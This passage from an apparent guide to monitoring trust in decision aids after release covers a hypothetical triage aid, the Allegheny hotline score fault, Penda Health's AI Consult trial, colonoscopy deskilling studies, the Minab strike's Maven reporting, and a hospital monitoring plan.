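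| Poor case-by-case discrimination: users take right and wrong advice about equally often | Show corrected confidence scores or evidence that users can check, and train them on typical mistakes | d′ rises in cases where user and aid first disagree, and final accuracy rises |

Poor discrimination is the hardest of these to fix. If neither the screen nor the training gives users any clue about which advice is wrong, further attempts to improve their judgement will probably fail. The hospital would do better to set a simple rule, such as following the aid for adults only, and ask the developer to improve the aid's advice about children.

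Testing a remedy requires more nurses than checking an aid against a limit, because the hospital has to compare two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30%, it would need about 353 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group. With ten such decisions per nurse and the design effect of 1.9 from the earlier example, that means about 68 nurses per group. To test a change to the screen, the hospital can instead have each nurse use both versions on different patients, in random order. This requires fewer nurses, because each nurse's general tendency to accept advice affects both results. The hospital can't test training this way because nurses can't forget what they have learned, so a small hospital may have to test it jointly with other hospitals.

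## Trust after a decision aid goes into use

A trust test covers one version of an aid, one group of users and the cases they see at the time. All of these change after release, so nurses whose trust matched a triage aid's reliability in spring may trust it too much or too little by winter.

### How trust and reliability drift apart

A triage aid's overall reliability can change when the mix of patients changes. If children make up 70% of patients during a winter outbreak instead of half, it falls from 75% to 69%, although the aid is still right for 90% of adults and 60% of children. Nurses who follow the aid only for adults can keep doing so. A new illness is more dangerous, because nobody yet knows how reliable the aid is for patients who have it.

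A model update can suddenly make users' habits wrong, even if it improves the aid overall and the screens look the same. Suppose an update raises the aid's reliability with children from 60% to 80% but lowers it with adults from 90% to 84%. Overall reliability rises from 75% to 82%. Nurses who still followed the aid only for adults would be right in 75.75% of cases, down from 78.75%. If they followed it for everyone, they would be right in 82%.

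Long runs of success give users less reason to check. If an aid is right 98% of the time, about 36% of users will see no errors in their first 50 cases. Checking less is sensible if the aid is that reliable, but it becomes complacency when users miss mistakes they once caught easily.

False alarms reduce users' trust. People who have learned to dismiss an alert may keep dismissing it after the developer has fixed it, because they no longer look at the cases that would show the improvement.

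Users' own skills may also fade. Suppose nurses' unaided accuracy with children drops from 67.5% to 58%. The aid is right 60% of the time for children, so following it is now the better choice. A hospital that only compared its nurses with the aid would conclude that relying on the aid for children had become appropriate, but would miss that the best accuracy from a simple rule had fallen from 78.75% to 75%.

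| Change | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|
| New kinds of case | Number of patients in each operating condition, and the aid's reliability in a recent sample with known answers |
| Model update | Software version stored with each piece of advice, and each version's results on the same cases |
| Less checking after long success | Share of wrong advice that users accept in practice cases |
| Alerts ignored after false alarms | Share of alerts that reviewers judge right, beside the share that users act on |
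| Fading skill | Users' accuracy with the aid switched off |

### Telling a change in users from a change in the aid

The agreement rate is the easiest figure to monitor, but it can stay level while both the aid and its users get worse. In this invented example, nurses start exactly at the hospital's limits of 40% and 15%:

| Of 400 patients | At release | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 255 of 300 | 221 of 260 |
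| Wrong advice accepted | 40 of 100 | 74 of 140 |
| Agreement rate | 73.75% | 73.75% |
| Wrong decisions | 85 | 113 |

The aid now gives wrong advice on 40 more patients. If nurses had accepted the same shares of right and wrong advice as before, they would have made 95 wrong decisions, so the aid's decline explains 10 of the 28 extra wrong decisions. The other 18 occurred because the overreliance rate rose from 40% to 53%.

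That rise doesn't prove that the nurses have become careless, because the aid's new mistakes may be harder to spot. The hospital can test this by giving nurses simulated patients with stored advice from the original test. If they accept more of the wrong advice than nurses did at release, the users have changed. Running the current software on the original patients shows whether an update has changed the aid, and running it on recent patients shows whether new cases have made it less reliable.

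Staff turnover can also look like a change in behaviour. If the nurses who took the first test still accept 40% of the wrong advice and newer colleagues accept 65%, the hospital should look at how it trains new staff.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond when a decision aid already in use malfunctions. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for risk. It marks the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, which workers can skip only with a supervisor's approval.

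The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers did. Their analysis covered 11,802 referrals and left out calls that the law required workers to investigate.

Workers clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but their choices followed the risk scores more closely afterwards. Among calls whose recalculated scores warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

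Workers also resisted some of the tool's mistakes. They investigated 66% of all calls that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have noticed real danger, because after the visits social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

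The workers told correct scores from faulty ones better than participants in most laboratory experiments have. They may have done so because they had heard the call and could still see the correct records, while the score was calculated from faulty copies. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

The comparison has limits. The recalculated score is what the model should have displayed, but it could still be wrong about the family. Visit outcomes are available only for calls that workers chose to investigate. Many scores were only slightly off, and a worker who ignored a small error did little harm. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, worked with county staff and had funding from the Hillman Foundation. They studied past records, so they could not test which feature of the hotline helped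 workers most.

The workers judged individual cases well, but they do not seem to have discovered the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. A hospital could catch this kind of fault without relying on users by recalculating a sample of the previous day's advice from the original records every night.

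### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

In a study in Kenya, the opposite problem occurred, and users at first ignored advice that was mostly good. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, developed AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a patient's record while the clinician fills it in. A green tick means the tool found no problem, a yellow bell marks advice, and a red pop-up shows a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it.

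*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups within each of 15 clinics. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the alerts it would have given but displayed nothing.

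During the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and the rate was similar for clinicians with and without the tool. Those with the tool were therefore seldom acting on it. Penda reviewed the alerts, judged them generally good and began a more active rollout. Respected colleagues explained the tool's strengths and limits, coaches worked with individuals, and clinicians saw how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'.

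The unresolved rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in shadow mode. This comparison separates changes in the clinicians' behavior from changes in the software, because a more lenient tool would have lowered both rates.

Care seems to have improved as well. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows how many fewer errors they found among clinicians with the tool, with 95% intervals:

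| Type of error | First month | After the active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% fewer (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% fewer (6.8% to 18.3%) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% fewer (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% fewer (1.0% to 18.8%) |

The random assignment makes this good evidence that the whole package reduced errors in the written records. The evidence that the active rollout helped is weaker, because Penda also made the tool faster and rewrote its instructions during the first month, and did not randomize which users received coaching. The improvement in treatment between the two periods is just short of statistical significance, based on the published intervals (p ≈ 0.07), and the benefit for the choice of tests did not grow.

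The unresolved rate is also a poor target for calibrated trust, because it counts every rejected alert as a failure, even if the clinician was right. Korom and colleagues partly checked for this by comparing the colour of the last alert with the doctors' ratings:

| Last alert | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
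| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Unresolved red alerts were a warning sign when they concerned diagnosis or treatment, but not when they concerned tests, though few visits ended with a red alert about tests. Coaching clinicians to clear all red alerts could therefore waste their effort. Green ticks did not rule out errors, since doctors found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick. However, two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

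During the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts. They may have learned to practice better medicine, or to write notes that drew fewer red responses. Patients' own reports don't show which: 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI staff co-wrote the study, and OpenAI funded it and took part in the analysis.

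The averages also hid that coaching helped some clinicians only briefly. Those with the highest unresolved rates got worse again towards the end, possibly because they had stopped engaging with the tool.

Penda's engineers also found that clinicians ignored some alerts for reasons unrelated to trust. In early testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. Some advice also arrived after the decision because the tool responded slowly.

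### Detection rates with the AI switched off

Skill is harder to monitor than acceptance, because users can perform well with a good aid even after their own skill has declined. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a decline at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. After introducing the AI in late 2021, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, measuring how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

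| | Before introduction | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

In a study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) after they began using AI regularly. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers suspect that regular use of AI made the doctors less attentive when it was off.

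But detection was also lower with the AI on than before anyone used it. This would happen if doctors had lost some skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss, or if a change in patients or workload affected every examination. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points to this extra work as another possible explanation for the fall in detection.

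The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, they could not adjust for everything, and they had no comparison centres working without AI over the same months. The European Commission and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science funded the study. One author had received consultancy fees and a device loan from Olympus, which makes the AI system.

A Norwegian trial found no clear drop in doctors' polyp detection after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9% and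 36.3%, with no significant change after adjustment for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of attention may disappear once people get used to working without AI again. However, the trial does not rule out lasting harm, because its interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also counted larger polyps, whose size doctors estimated by eye, rather than laboratory-confirmed adenomas.

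*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal. The Polish researchers later called their work hypothesis-generating, in a reply printed with a letter that has the same title as the study. In that letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice is acceptable if doctors use the time for other parts of the examination and can still work safely when the AI fails. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. This is good advice whether or not the Polish finding holds up, because a hospital that records only assisted performance could not detect a loss of skill.

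### Two military cases

Wartime incidents provide much weaker evidence about trust, because outsiders rarely see the records and several things usually go wrong at once. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the crews' trust may have matched the system's record against missiles, but operating among many friendly aircraft was a new condition, and many other factors contributed.

On February 28, 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a military site. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to that database.

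US planners used Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps prepare target lists. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag outdated information. They also blamed the old intelligence, the rush to prepare targets, and deep cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths.

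Palantir disputes that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. Former military officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) also blamed the people who had left stale data in the system, not the AI. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

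The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026. The Banner and Backbone newsletter *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight* reports that Palantir's technology chief has called Bloomberg's account of the inquiry inaccurate. The main official finding made public is from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

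The officials' account and Palantir's denial may be compatible, because software can meet its contract while its users expect it to do more. The Los Angeles Times article cites two people familiar with the contracts, who said it is not unusual for military staff to understand such tools differently from the written terms. If that happened here, staff trusted Maven to perform a check its contract did not require, and a record of how often they agreed with it would not have revealed the mistake. Asking staff which checks Maven performed, and comparing their answers with its specification, might have revealed it. Nobody has published how often staff accepted right and wrong targets, so the size of any overreliance is unknown.

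### A monitoring plan

The triage hospital can monitor the aid and its nurses with a few regular checks. Each quarter, every nurse could judge 20 simulated patients in paid training time, ten with stored advice and ten with the aid off. If half of the stored advice is wrong, 60 nurses will make 300 decisions with wrong advice. At the correlation of 0.1 assumed for the original test, those decisions are enough to estimate the overreliance rate to within about 7 percentage points. The nurses' judgments without advice show whether their skills are fading. Nurses will know they are being tested, so the trend from quarter to quarter is more informative than the level.

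The hospital should also review real decisions, including ones in which nurses followed the aid. Suppose nurses see 4,000 patients a month and still behave as they did at release:

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse accepted it (2,950) | 2,550 | 400 |
| Nurse overrode it (1,050) | 450 wrong overrides | 600 right overrides |

Reviewing only the overrides would show that 57% were right, which would help identify the aid's weaknesses and the nurses' mistaken doubts. But it would miss all 400 cases in which nurses accepted wrong advice. Each month, the hospital could have doctors review a random 100 overrides and 100 acceptances, once 30 days have passed, without showing them the advice. If 57 of the overrides were right and 14 of the acceptances were wrong, the estimated overreliance rate would be 41%. Given random variation in the sample of acceptances alone, the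 rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 52%, so the hospital should combine at least three months of reviews before drawing conclusions.

Before an update goes live, the new version can run in shadow mode beside the old one. The hospital then compares their reliability in each operating condition, using both recent patients and a fixed set that the developer has never seen. If the update changes the conditions in which nurses should follow the aid, the nurses need new training and the updated aid needs a new user test. An update that only corrects spelling on the screen does not justify a new test. For an update that changes the wording of advice, a small test with both wordings is usually enough.

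The hospital should decide in advance which results will make it act:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The aid's inputs are missing or wrong | Suspend the affected advice immediately and tell the nurses |
| The aid becomes less accurate than nurses alone in a condition where they used to follow it | Stop giving advice in that condition until the developer fixes it |
| Nurses accept more of the same stored wrong advice than at release | Check workload and staffing, then retrain and retest |
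| Most overrides are wrong | Look for false alarms or slow advice, then show nurses the reviewed cases |
| Nurses' accuracy falls with the aid off | Schedule more practice without it |
| Nurses make costlier mistakes with the aid than without it | Withdraw the aid |

One bad month should lead to a closer look at the aid rather than its withdrawal, unless the inputs are faulty or there is serious harm. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

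The hospital needs a current comparison to know whether nurses do better with the aid than without it, because the 67.5% measured before release may be out of date. It could switch the aid off on a few randomly chosen shifts, which would also give nurses practice working without it. If the aid has become so good that switching it off would endanger patients, simulated cases are safer. The hospital would then need them even more, because nurses will have to manage without the aid whenever it fails.
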